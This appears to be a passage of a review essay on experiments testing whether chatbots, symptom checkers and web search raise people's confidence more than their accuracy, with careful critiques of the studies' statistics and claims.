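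GPT-4o seemed to improve people's opinion of chatbots, although it had not improved their own answers. Its users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, while users of the other two models were not. When asked to justify their choices, two participants appeared to have treated the chatbot as a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

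Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced the three they tested. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first loss. The second loss might persist even with a perfect model if users still had to choose from a list. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead real users to make better decisions.

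### When the researchers do the typing

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, avoided the first of these losses by entering the cases themselves. They asked 600 people in Germany to judge the urgency of a case based on a real patient's own description, then to judge it again after seeing an answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's answer and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's. Participants were randomly assigned to a tool, so a second attempt alone can't explain the difference.

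Ada mainly helped people recognize when they didn't need a doctor. When self-care was enough, the share of cases that participants judged correctly rose from 13% to 37% with Ada and fell from 16% to 8% with ChatGPT. Most people kept their first answer (73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT).

The trial didn't measure confidence, but Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools. Those who were sure of their first assessment said they would act on it and were unlikely to look anything up. If people behave this way at home, those who consult a tool will start out less sure than the average participant in an experiment, where everyone has to consult one.

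Some interviewees became less certain after consulting a tool. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but felt confused after ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Others decided to see a doctor quickly after getting conflicting information. A consultation can therefore do harm by lowering confidence in a correct judgment, though the likely harm in such a case is an unnecessary appointment rather than a missed emergency.

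### Can people tell bad medical advice from good?

Users need to recognise bad advice before they can withhold their confidence from it, and Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found little sign that they can. They took patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. Laypeople then read a mixture of the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing which were which.

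| Answers | Judged valid | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

Lay readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. But an answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so the label didn't always mean the answer was wrong. Physicians who knew which answers came from an AI also rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the physicians who knew the source had helped to set the accuracy labels. Some of the lay readers' trust may therefore have been more reasonable than the paper's title suggests.

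Shekar and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own judgment only in a separate experiment, where participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The guesses were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, but average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong guesses. Participants were overconfident about who wrote the advice, but this doesn't show whether they were overconfident in judging its quality.

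Readers did much better in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's high fever. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that each accurate reply was accurate, while 11% to 36% agreed that each inaccurate one was. Participants also trusted the inaccurate replies less, by about two points on a seven-point scale.

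The two results may differ because the errors came from different sources. Denecke and Gabarron instructed an AI to write inaccurate replies, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than those GPT-3 made while answering normally. They also labelled the replies themselves, without a clinician checking them. Even in what may have been an easier test, more than a third of participants accepted inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a symptom of a serious condition.

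### What the health studies show about confidence

None of these studies found that average confidence rose without a rise in accuracy. Both rose among Lau and Coiera's students and the medical students in Chiba. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, triage didn't improve and confidence didn't rise. There is better evidence for the concern that people can tell little from their confidence about which of their answers are wrong, even when they have consulted nothing.

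These studies can't rule out that consulting a tool inflates confidence. The ones that measured confidence before and after the consultation had no control group, while Bean and colleagues had a control group but didn't measure confidence beforehand. The before-and-after studies also didn't measure confidence as a percentage, so their ratings can't be compared directly with accuracy.

Two further trials would fill only part of the gap. Under the protocol for *Examining the impact of a symptom assessment application on patient-physician interaction*, researchers plan to measure real emergency department patients' certainty about their triage decision before and after they use a symptom app. The researchers count a five-point change as meaningful but will look for it only among patients who use the app, so they will have no comparison group for certainty.

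The other is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which randomly assigned 6,360 adults to consult either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. Each participant judged one of 48 cases before and after using their tool, so the trial adds a comparison group to Levine and Mehrotra's design. The registry lists the trial as completed, but its entry contains no results and doesn't mention confidence. The trial also excluded people who gave "don't know" as a diagnosis, so it can't show whether a chatbot makes people less willing to admit uncertainty.

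## Does searching the web make people think they know more than they do?

Levine and Mehrotra's participants felt no surer of their medical judgments after searching the web. Other researchers have found that searching raises confidence, but most measured people's confidence in their own knowledge, not in a particular answer.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on this question in *Searching for Explanations*. They gave people questions such as how a zipper works or why the moon has phases. Half the participants looked up the answers online, and the other half received the explanations that a search would have turned up. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

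Both groups got the same information, and knowing how a zipper works is little help in explaining an unrelated topic, so the searchers hadn't just learned more. People were also told to imagine having no outside help, which should have stopped them from counting what they could look up. *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2023) describes another comparison, in which searching for a page raised people's ratings of their own knowledge but clicking on a link to the same information did not. Ratings rose even when the search turned up nothing helpful.

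However, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher and colleagues never tested whether participants could explain the topics. The searchers and readers had no reason to differ in real ability, so searching probably raised confidence without raising accuracy. But without a test, we can't tell whether the searchers overestimated their ability or the readers underestimated theirs.

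### Predicting a score without Google

Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, compared people's confidence with their scores. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes the eight experiments Ward published in 2021. In the first, participants answered ten general knowledge questions either from memory or with Google. They then rated themselves on a scale of "cognitive self-esteem", which includes statements such as "I feel good about my ability to remember things". Google users got more answers right, but they also rated their memory more highly.

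In the third experiment, participants took a quiz with or without Google, saw the correct answers, and predicted how they would do on a second quiz without Google. Those who had used Google expected higher scores on the second quiz than the others, but did no better.

Ward also told some people who had worked without Google that they had got eight out of ten right, whatever their real score. Those who believed it were about as confident in their memory as the Google users. This suggests that people treat a score achieved with Google much like one they earned themselves, which is close to what Koch proposes about essays written with an LLM. But people who already thought highly of their memory were probably more likely to believe the false score, which weakens the comparison.

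Two changes to the procedure removed much of the effect. When people had to write down their own answer before searching, they rated their abilities lower and predicted lower scores than people who simply searched. In another experiment, Ward delayed Google's results by 25 seconds. *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Ward's business school, Texas McCombs, reports that users of this "slow Google" were no more confident in their own knowledge than people without Google, and predicted no higher scores.

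### Does Google raise confidence, or does failure lower it?

People who take a quiz from memory find out how many answers they don't know, but people who use Google may not. If nobody rates their memory before the quiz, a difference between the two groups' ratings afterwards could mean that Google raised one group's confidence, that failure lowered the other's, or both.

Ward's results for questions of different difficulty suggest that failure plays a part. In an early experiment, 359 people answered easy, moderate or hard questions with or without Google and then rated their memory from 1 to 7:

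| Questions | Without Google | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.31 | 5.43 |
| Moderate | 4.26 | 4.92 |
| Hard | 4.67 | 4.80 |

The difference was statistically significant only for moderately difficult questions. According to Ward, these questions make people feel that they know the answer, and Google then seems to confirm that feeling. People don't need Google for easy questions, and with hard ones they can easily tell that the answer came from somewhere else.

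But people who answered moderate questions without Google had the lowest rating in the table. They rated their memory lower than people who had faced the hard questions, perhaps because missing a question is more discouraging when you feel you should know the answer. Google users' ratings varied much less. At least some of the 0.66-point gap may therefore come from the unaided group losing confidence.

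After both moderate and hard questions, Google users expected to score higher on a second quiz than unaided people did. Ward found that unaided people's predictions correlated strongly with their first scores (0.84), while Google users' predictions had almost no relation to theirs (0.11). This makes sense if nearly everyone with Google did well, because a high score would then be a poor guide to what a person can remember.

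In another early experiment, with 511 people, Ward added a group that got no instructions about Google. They rated themselves no differently from people forbidden to use it, so the ban itself probably hadn't lowered people's self-ratings. Using Google had no significant effect on nine other measures, including general self-esteem, mood and confidence in social skills. It therefore seems unlikely that Google just put people in a better mood, though each participant completed only one of the nine questionnaires, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

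Flanagin and Lew tested more directly how much trying to answer from memory first affects people's confidence. In their first study, 178 Americans answered 15 trivia questions. Some searched immediately, some thought for at least six seconds before searching, and some typed an answer to every question before they could search. They then predicted their score on a similar quiz without a search engine. The first two groups both expected to get about 73% right, while the group that typed answers first expected 62%.

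In the second study, all 266 participants first answered the questions from memory. Some then searched for the answers, some received the answers without searching, and the rest got no further information.

| After answering from memory | Rating of own memory, out of 5 | Predicted score without a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the answers | 3.70 | 67% |
| Received the answers | 3.38 | 65% |
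| No further information | 3.36 | 64% |

Searching still improved people's opinion of their memory, but predicted scores did not differ significantly between the groups. A three-point difference would be hard to detect with fewer than 100 people in each group. Even so, these results suggest that much of the effect on predictions disappears once everyone has tested themselves, while the effect on their general opinion of their memory is harder to remove.

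In Flanagin and Lew's third study, 472 people followed the same procedure but estimated how they had done compared with everyone else. The weakest half overestimated their rank whether or not they had searched. The best performers tended to underestimate theirs only when they had no access to the answers. Access raised their confidence, which made their estimates more accurate.

### Why would searching have this effect?

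Researchers offer three main explanations: people mistake what they found for what they knew, take the ease of searching as a sign of knowledge, or treat the web as a partner in remembering. These can all be true at once, but their predictions differ.

If people mistake information they find online for their own knowledge, they should misremember where their answers came from. Ward tested this in the eighth experiment. Participants answered 50 questions from memory, with Google, or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They later saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or with the internet. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to credit their own memory with an answer they had found online.

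This is the most direct evidence for source confusion, but Google and Wikipedia differ in more than how noticeable they are. Wikipedia users have to look through an article to find the answer, which takes longer and may leave a more distinct memory. Source confusion also can't fully explain Fisher and colleagues' results. When a search turns up nothing helpful, people have no answer to mistake for their own, and they couldn't mistake an answer about zippers for knowledge of a different subject. The confusion would have to spread from particular facts to people's overall sense of what they know.

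The effect does seem weaker when the source is more noticeable. In two experiments reported in *Mind or Machine?*, people who got information from a conversational digital agent did not rate their own cognitive abilities more highly, unlike those who used a search engine. With a more humanlike agent, the ratings may have been lower than those of people who worked alone. Asking someone else, even a machine, may remind people that they didn't know the answer. The experiments measured people's confidence in themselves, so they don't show that people are more cautious about what the agent tells them.

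The second explanation is fluency, or how easily a text reads or an answer comes, whether or not it is true. When people search their own memory, a quick answer is often a sign that they know the subject. Search engines also answer quickly, and people may mistake that ease for the ease of remembering. Hamilton and Qi (2023), in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, apply this argument to features such as Google's knowledge panels and featured snippets, which show an answer directly, so users find it faster and with less effort. They conclude that easy retrieval inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge.

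Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated Fisher and colleagues' effect in four experiments and looked for the part of a search that causes it. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who only read the same explanations. Pictures on the web pages did not explain the difference. In the last experiment, participants who didn't search but saw a list of search results, with the usual short previews, before reading the explanations were as confident as those who had searched.

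The effect therefore does not depend on the act of searching. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews make the text that follows seem familiar, just as a brief glance at something can make a person feel they have seen it before when they look at it properly. This may also explain why receiving the answers had no such effect in Flanagin and Lew's second study, since those participants presumably saw no list of results.

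Searching can also lower confidence. For the doctoral thesis *Searching for Information in the Digital Age* (2022), Eliseev ran nine experiments on looking up explanations, looking up translations and solving word-search puzzles. People became more confident in their knowledge when features of the search made it feel easy, and less confident when it felt difficult. Searching for explanations made people more confident but didn't help them learn.

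Not every result fits the fluency account. In Flanagin and Lew's first study, people who had to pause and think before searching predicted the same scores as those who searched immediately, although their search should have felt less fluent. The effect of Ward's 25-second delay has more than one possible explanation, because the delay makes Google less fluent but also gives people time to try to remember the answer and notice that they can't.

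*The paradox of information abundance* describes a related problem with text that people didn't search for. Participants found ChatGPT's detailed answers to how-to questions more trustworthy and informative than Google's shorter ones, but on a surprise test they remembered more from Google's. The researchers attribute this partly to fluency. They hid which tool had produced each answer, so participants' opinions of Google and ChatGPT can't explain the difference.

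The third explanation comes from research on transactive memory, in which people share the work of remembering. In a couple, one person might keep track of birthdays and the other of bills, and each knows what to ask the other. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, in *Google effects on memory* (2011), proposed that people now use the internet in the same way. People remembered less of the information they expected to have access to later, but remembered better where to find it. Ward argues that Google supplies information so quickly and unobtrusively that people lose track of which knowledge is in their own memory and which is online.

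If so, the effect should be stronger with a familiar tool. In an early experiment with 68 people, Ward found that participants claimed more answers as their own after using Google than after using Lycos, a search engine that few people used. The evidence was weak (p = .043). Flanagin and Lew describe an experiment by Hamilton and Yao in which people who searched on their own phone or laptop rated their cognitive abilities higher than people who searched on a laboratory's device. But a familiar tool is usually easier to use, so both results fit the fluency account just as well.

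Other evidence for the partner account is weaker still. Sparrow and colleagues also reported that difficult questions make people think of computers, but a replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, did not confirm this. The failed replication doesn't undermine their separate finding about remembering where to look. Flanagin and Lew asked people how much having information online was like knowing it themselves. Those who searched saw no more similarity than those who got no information, even though the searchers rated their own memory more highly.

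Fluency has the most support of the three explanations, because Eliseev and Marsh produced the effect with only a list of results and Eliseev reversed it by making searches feel difficult. But fluency probably doesn't explain all of the effect, since committing to an answer first lowers people's predictions much more than a short pause does. Flanagin and Lew suggest that answering first may help people monitor what they know and see more clearly which knowledge is theirs.

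### Confidence in the answer itself

A few experiments came closer to the question about chatbots by testing whether people, after using the internet, overestimate the quality of the answer they have just given. Pieschl (2021) had people write explanations with or without the internet and scored what they wrote. Those who used it overestimated the quality of their explanations more than those who didn't.

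Mattes and Pieschl tried to replicate this with 166 people in Germany. Each participant wrote explanations for questions taken from Fisher and colleagues, such as why Swiss cheese has holes, and had 15 minutes for each. Before and after writing, they rated their confidence in the quality of their answer from 1 to 7. Two raters who didn't know whether a participant had used the internet scored the answers from 0 to 7.

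People overestimated their scores by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it before writing their answers, and by 0.55 and 0.25 afterwards. The internet therefore inflated confidence by about a third of a point. The effect was small, at less than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 in Pieschl's earlier experiment. The evidence is weaker than the reported p values of .031 and .035 suggest, because they match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give about .06 and .07, just above the usual .05 threshold.

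Mattes and Pieschl suspected that participants and raters had different ideas of a good answer. A participant might be satisfied with a simple account of how the heart pumps blood, while the raters wanted to know how its parts work together. In the second half of the experiment, Mattes and Pieschl showed participants the scoring guide and asked them to use it when rating their confidence. Participants became less confident while the quality of their answers stayed the same, so overestimation fell. Those who used the internet now rated their answers about accurately.

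The guide reduced overestimation overall, but there was no clear evidence that it reduced the extra overestimation caused by the internet. After writing with the guide, people without the internet slightly underestimated their answers, so a gap remained between the two conditions even though internet users were no longer overconfident. Still, the result shows that some apparent overconfidence can come from disagreement about what counts as a good answer. This is less of a problem with factual questions, which have one correct answer.

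Dunn, Gaspar and colleagues (2021) used such questions in *Distributed metacognition*, an online experiment with 194 people. According to Mattes and Pieschl, participants judged their performance less accurately when they used the internet, and internet use made them more overconfident when they looked back on their answers than when they predicted how they would do. Dunn and colleagues also found that discrimination was worse with the internet, so people's confidence was less useful for finding their mistakes.

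Searching can also make people believe something false. *New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the main finding of a *Nature* paper by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues was that searching online to evaluate false news stories can make people more likely to believe them. If the search results repeat a false story, a person who trusts them will become more confident and less accurate, even without mistaking the web's knowledge for their own.

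## Does an AI's answer raise confidence even when it is wrong?

A web search usually returns several pages that may disagree, while a chatbot gives a single answer, often with an explanation. If people become more confident mainly because they get an answer, a wrong answer should raise their confidence about as much as a right one.

Shaw and Nave could test this because their hidden instructions determined when the chatbot was wrong. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants got seven such puzzles and could use or ignore the chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that appeared beside each one. The chatbot added a short explanation to its answer, and when it was wrong, it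 always gave the tempting answer.

### One rating for seven puzzles

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

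After the last puzzle, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers at an average of 65.3 out of 100 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, access to it raised accuracy from 45.8% to roughly 51%. If we read the ratings as percentages, confidence rose by 11.7 points and accuracy by 5.5, so the chatbot increased overconfidence by about 6 points. This is much less than the 19.5 points by which people were overconfident without it.

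Shaw and Nave write in their abstract that using the AI increased confidence "even following errors". One overall rating can't show this, because it doesn't separate the answers people got right from those they got wrong.

Study 1 offers an indirect test, because some participants got more wrong advice than others by chance. Each additional puzzle with a wrong chatbot lowered a participant's expected accuracy by about 5.6 points, a seventh of the gap between 71.0% and 31.5%. Confidence fell by only 1.1 points per additional puzzle, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6. People who got more wrong advice therefore seem not to have noticed most of the resulting drop in their accuracy.

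### One rating for each puzzle

Study 3 is a better test because its 450 participants rated their confidence after every answer. Each solved one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot and could use it on the other six. Average confidence was 77.5 without the chatbot and 82.2 with it, and whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no reliable difference. The table therefore uses 82.2 for both cases.

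| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.5 | about 82 | about 82 |
| Accuracy | 52.7 | 74.4 | 37.7 |
| Overconfidence | 25 | 8 | 45 |

Access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 5 points whether the chatbot was right or wrong. When it was right, people were much less overconfident than when they worked alone, because their accuracy rose far more than their confidence. When it was wrong, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 45 points. Across both cases, accuracy rose by about 3 points and confidence by about 5, so overconfidence grew by only a point or two on average. That average would have been much larger if Shaw and Nave had made the chatbot wrong more often.

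The comparison has some weaknesses. Each participant gave only one rating without the chatbot, and losing a tool they had been using may itself have lowered their confidence. People also solved 37.7% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, so the ratings for those puzzles don't measure only how sure people were of wrong answers.

More confident answers were still more likely to be right. Among answers given with access to the chatbot, each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being right. The odds for an answer rated 90 were about 1.8 times those for an answer rated 60.

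### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly studied whether people would have preferred to give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in six films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer.

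The researchers picked details that people seldom describe in writing online, so that an LLM would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right, but all failed to name the car that one character drives. In Study 1a, the model answered live. In the later studies, participants saw one of three saved replies to each question.

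Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. In Study 1a, 314 people declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In Study 1b, with 310 participants, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Only Study 2, with 812 people, measured confidence. Half of the participants could consult the AI, and half of each group had money at stake. These are the results for those who didn't:

| Study 2, no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
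|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Correct | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Overconfidence | 2 | 66 |

People without the AI knew little and were about as unsure as they should have been. With it, their confidence rose 46 points and their accuracy fell 18, so the AI inflated their confidence relative to their accuracy by 64 points.

People with the AI said "I don't know" less often, but this explains only about half of their additional errors. Out of every 100 questions, they gave 34 more wrong answers than people without it. About 16 of these replaced an "I don't know", and the other 18 replaced a correct answer. Many of those correct answers were probably tentative guesses, given how unsure people were without the AI. Someone who vaguely remembers a red and white football shirt may well accept a chatbot's claim that it was yellow.

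Most people with the AI seem to have copied it. They asked for its advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Of the 18 saved replies, one gave an acceptable colour for the turtle, and another was arguably close enough on the colour of a football team's uniform. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and the participants scored 10%.

The published summaries of these results need careful reading. In the abstract, Marcoccia and colleagues write that confidence "nearly doubled". This is true of participants with money at stake, whose average rose from 37.7 to 73.5, but without stakes it rose to more than two and a half times its original level. They also say that people with the AI were right about a third as often as people without it. That figure pools the participants without stakes in Studies 2 to 4 (27.5% correct without the AI and 9.2% with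 it), while the confidence figures come from Study 2 alone.

Confidence ratings are also hard to interpret when someone has declined to answer. All participants were asked to rate their confidence in their answer after every question, apparently even if they had just written "I don't know". If those who declined chose 0, their ratings would have lowered the average mainly in the group without the AI, where more people declined.

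This can't explain much of the difference, though. Even if people rated every declined question 0, their confidence in the answers they did give would have averaged about 36 without the AI and 77 with it. If they rated declined questions above 0, the true difference would be larger.

### What money changed

In Studies 2 to 4, participants with money at stake earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. They could therefore expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. Study 3, with 843 people, repeated the rule before every question and dropped the confidence ratings, in case the ratings had encouraged people to guess. Study 4, with 853 people, displayed the AI's reply automatically.

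| | Declined: without AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people who had the AI more accurate in all three studies, by 5 to 7 points. In Studies 3 and 4 it also made them somewhat more willing to decline. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so with the AI. They found no evidence in any of the three studies that the AI weakened the effect.

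People also asked for advice on fewer questions when they could lose money (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). This may be why they were more accurate. But the researchers didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so part of the improvement may have come from using a search engine.

Financial stakes had little effect on people's confidence in answers given with the AI. In Study 2, that confidence averaged 75.9 without stakes and 73.5 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with stakes, the AI inflated confidence by 52 points. On these averages, a participant with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for a participant without it.

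Unrequested advice had much the same effect as requested advice. This is unsurprising, because participants without stakes in Study 3 requested advice for nearly every question, so showing it automatically in Study 4 added little. Study 4 didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether unrequested advice makes people more confident.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. Because the first group got both money and feedback, we can't tell which mattered.

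This looks like a large improvement in how people handled bad advice, but they also became much better at the puzzles without any advice:

| Accuracy in Study 3 | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice from a chatbot lowered people's accuracy, compared with working alone, by 12 points without incentives and feedback and by 19 points with them. Incentives and feedback made people more accurate in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from bad advice. Confidence may have been slightly lower in the group that got them, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .066).

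### Guessing one's score with ChatGPT

The advice in these experiments was wrong at least half the time. Fernandes and colleagues instead gave people ordinary GPT-4o, with no hidden instructions, to use on 20 law-school logic questions. In Study 1, participants had to consult it at least once per question. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, so participants did slightly worse than if they had submitted its answers.

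On average, participants thought they had answered 16.5 questions correctly, but none scored above 16. The confidence ratings they gave after each question averaged 82.5 for correct answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. These ratings distinguished correct answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.62).

Participants also guessed how they would have scored without ChatGPT, and their average guess was 11.6 out of 20. If they would really have scored about 9.5, like the earlier sample, they overestimated their unaided score by about 2.2 questions and their score with ChatGPT by 3.5. The difference of about 1.4 questions, or 7 percentage points, is a rough estimate of how much overconfidence the AI added. It relies on guesses about a test that people hadn't taken and on a comparison with different people. It is close to the inflation of about 6 points in Shaw and Nave's first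 study, and both results suggest that much of the overconfidence would have existed without the AI.

In Study 2, people who used the AI still overestimated their scores even when offered extra pay for judging them accurately, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the overestimates.

The most widely publicised finding concerns the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves the most. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from a Finnish computing institute, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that with AI the effect "vanishes". This might suggest that low and high scorers overestimated themselves by the same amount, but in Study 1 they did not:

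| Group | People | Actual score | Guessed score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorers | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second group | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third group | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest scorers | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest scorers overestimated their scores by almost three questions more than the highest scorers did. But this doesn't prove that they were worse at judging themselves. If everybody guessed 17, the lowest scorers would overestimate the most because they had scored lowest.

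Fernandes and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that separates a person's skill from the general tendency to overestimate and from random error in the guesses. In the earlier sample without AI, the model's estimates still showed less skilled people judging themselves less accurately. Among the ChatGPT users, the estimates no longer showed this effect, although the raw difference remained.

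Participants' scores also varied little. More than half scored 14, 15 or 16, close to what GPT-4o scored alone. When most people's scores depend on the same chatbot, the scores are a weaker measure of their own skill.

Welsch also says in the release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". In Study 1, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, had no significant relationship with overestimation.

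### What remains once the AI is gone

A person who has worked with an AI for some time might learn from it and have good reason to feel more capable. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, looked for such learning in a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab. In three sessions two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news photos with captions were real or AI-generated. Each session had four steps:

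1. Participants judged four items alone.
2. They discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer.
3. They judged the same items again.
4. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so its advice was unusually good. After the discussions, accuracy was 21 points higher on average. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer, and in only about 1% of those they began with a right one.

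According to MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, the conversations also often made people more confident about the item they had discussed. One participant went from 50% to 100% sure that a photo of the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 was real after the chatbot explained how investigators had reassembled the plane. The photo was real, so the extra confidence was justified.

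The benefit didn't extend to new items. Between the first session and the last, people's accuracy fell by 15.3 points on the items they judged alone at the end of a session, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot. But the study had no comparison group that judged the same items without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

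Accuracy at the start of sessions, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. If the chatbot did harm people's judgment, much of the harm may have worn off between sessions.

An earlier study by the same group found neither harm nor learning. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed similar items with an AI. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, then returned to 60% on new items without the AI.

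Stronger evidence that using AI can leave people less capable comes from education. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised mathematics, some with a tutor based on GPT-4. Students with the basic version did 48% better than the comparison group during practice but 17% worse on a later test without the tutor. A second version, designed to protect learning, avoided much of this loss.

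It is harder to establish whether people's confidence falls along with their ability. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of their 67 participants as people who doubted the chatbot at first but came to believe it had taught them something. They argue that these people felt more skilled while their performance declined. But the decline they cite is the average for all 67 participants, so it doesn't show that those 18 got worse. The classification also looks unreliable, because two participants each appear as examples in two of the five groups.

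Koch reports more direct evidence from a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues. People who worked with an AI became more confident in their own judgments when the AI expressed high confidence, and they remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Together with the education experiment, this raises the possibility that people stay confident even as they lose skill. To show that, a study would have to compare people who had used the AI with people who never had, measuring the confidence and accuracy of their unaided answers.

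### Why do people become surer?

Shaw and Nave attribute their results to "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately delegate part of a task but still reason for themselves.

To measure the difference, they looked at what happened when people consulted a wrong chatbot. If people gave its answer, this counted as surrender, and if they rejected it and solved the puzzle, as offloading. Across the three studies, 73% of these consultations ended in surrender and 20% in offloading. (In the rest, people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one.)

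This measure is based only on people's answers, so it doesn't show how much they thought. Shaw and Nave would count it as surrender even if someone worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle for several minutes, arrived at 10 cents, and then found that the chatbot agreed. This probably happened often, because when the chatbot was wrong, it always gave the tempting answer, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

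In Study 1, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although people consulted it on only 53% of the puzzles. If it had no effect on the other puzzles, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where they consulted it. People gave its wrong answer on 80% of those puzzles, so in most of these cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

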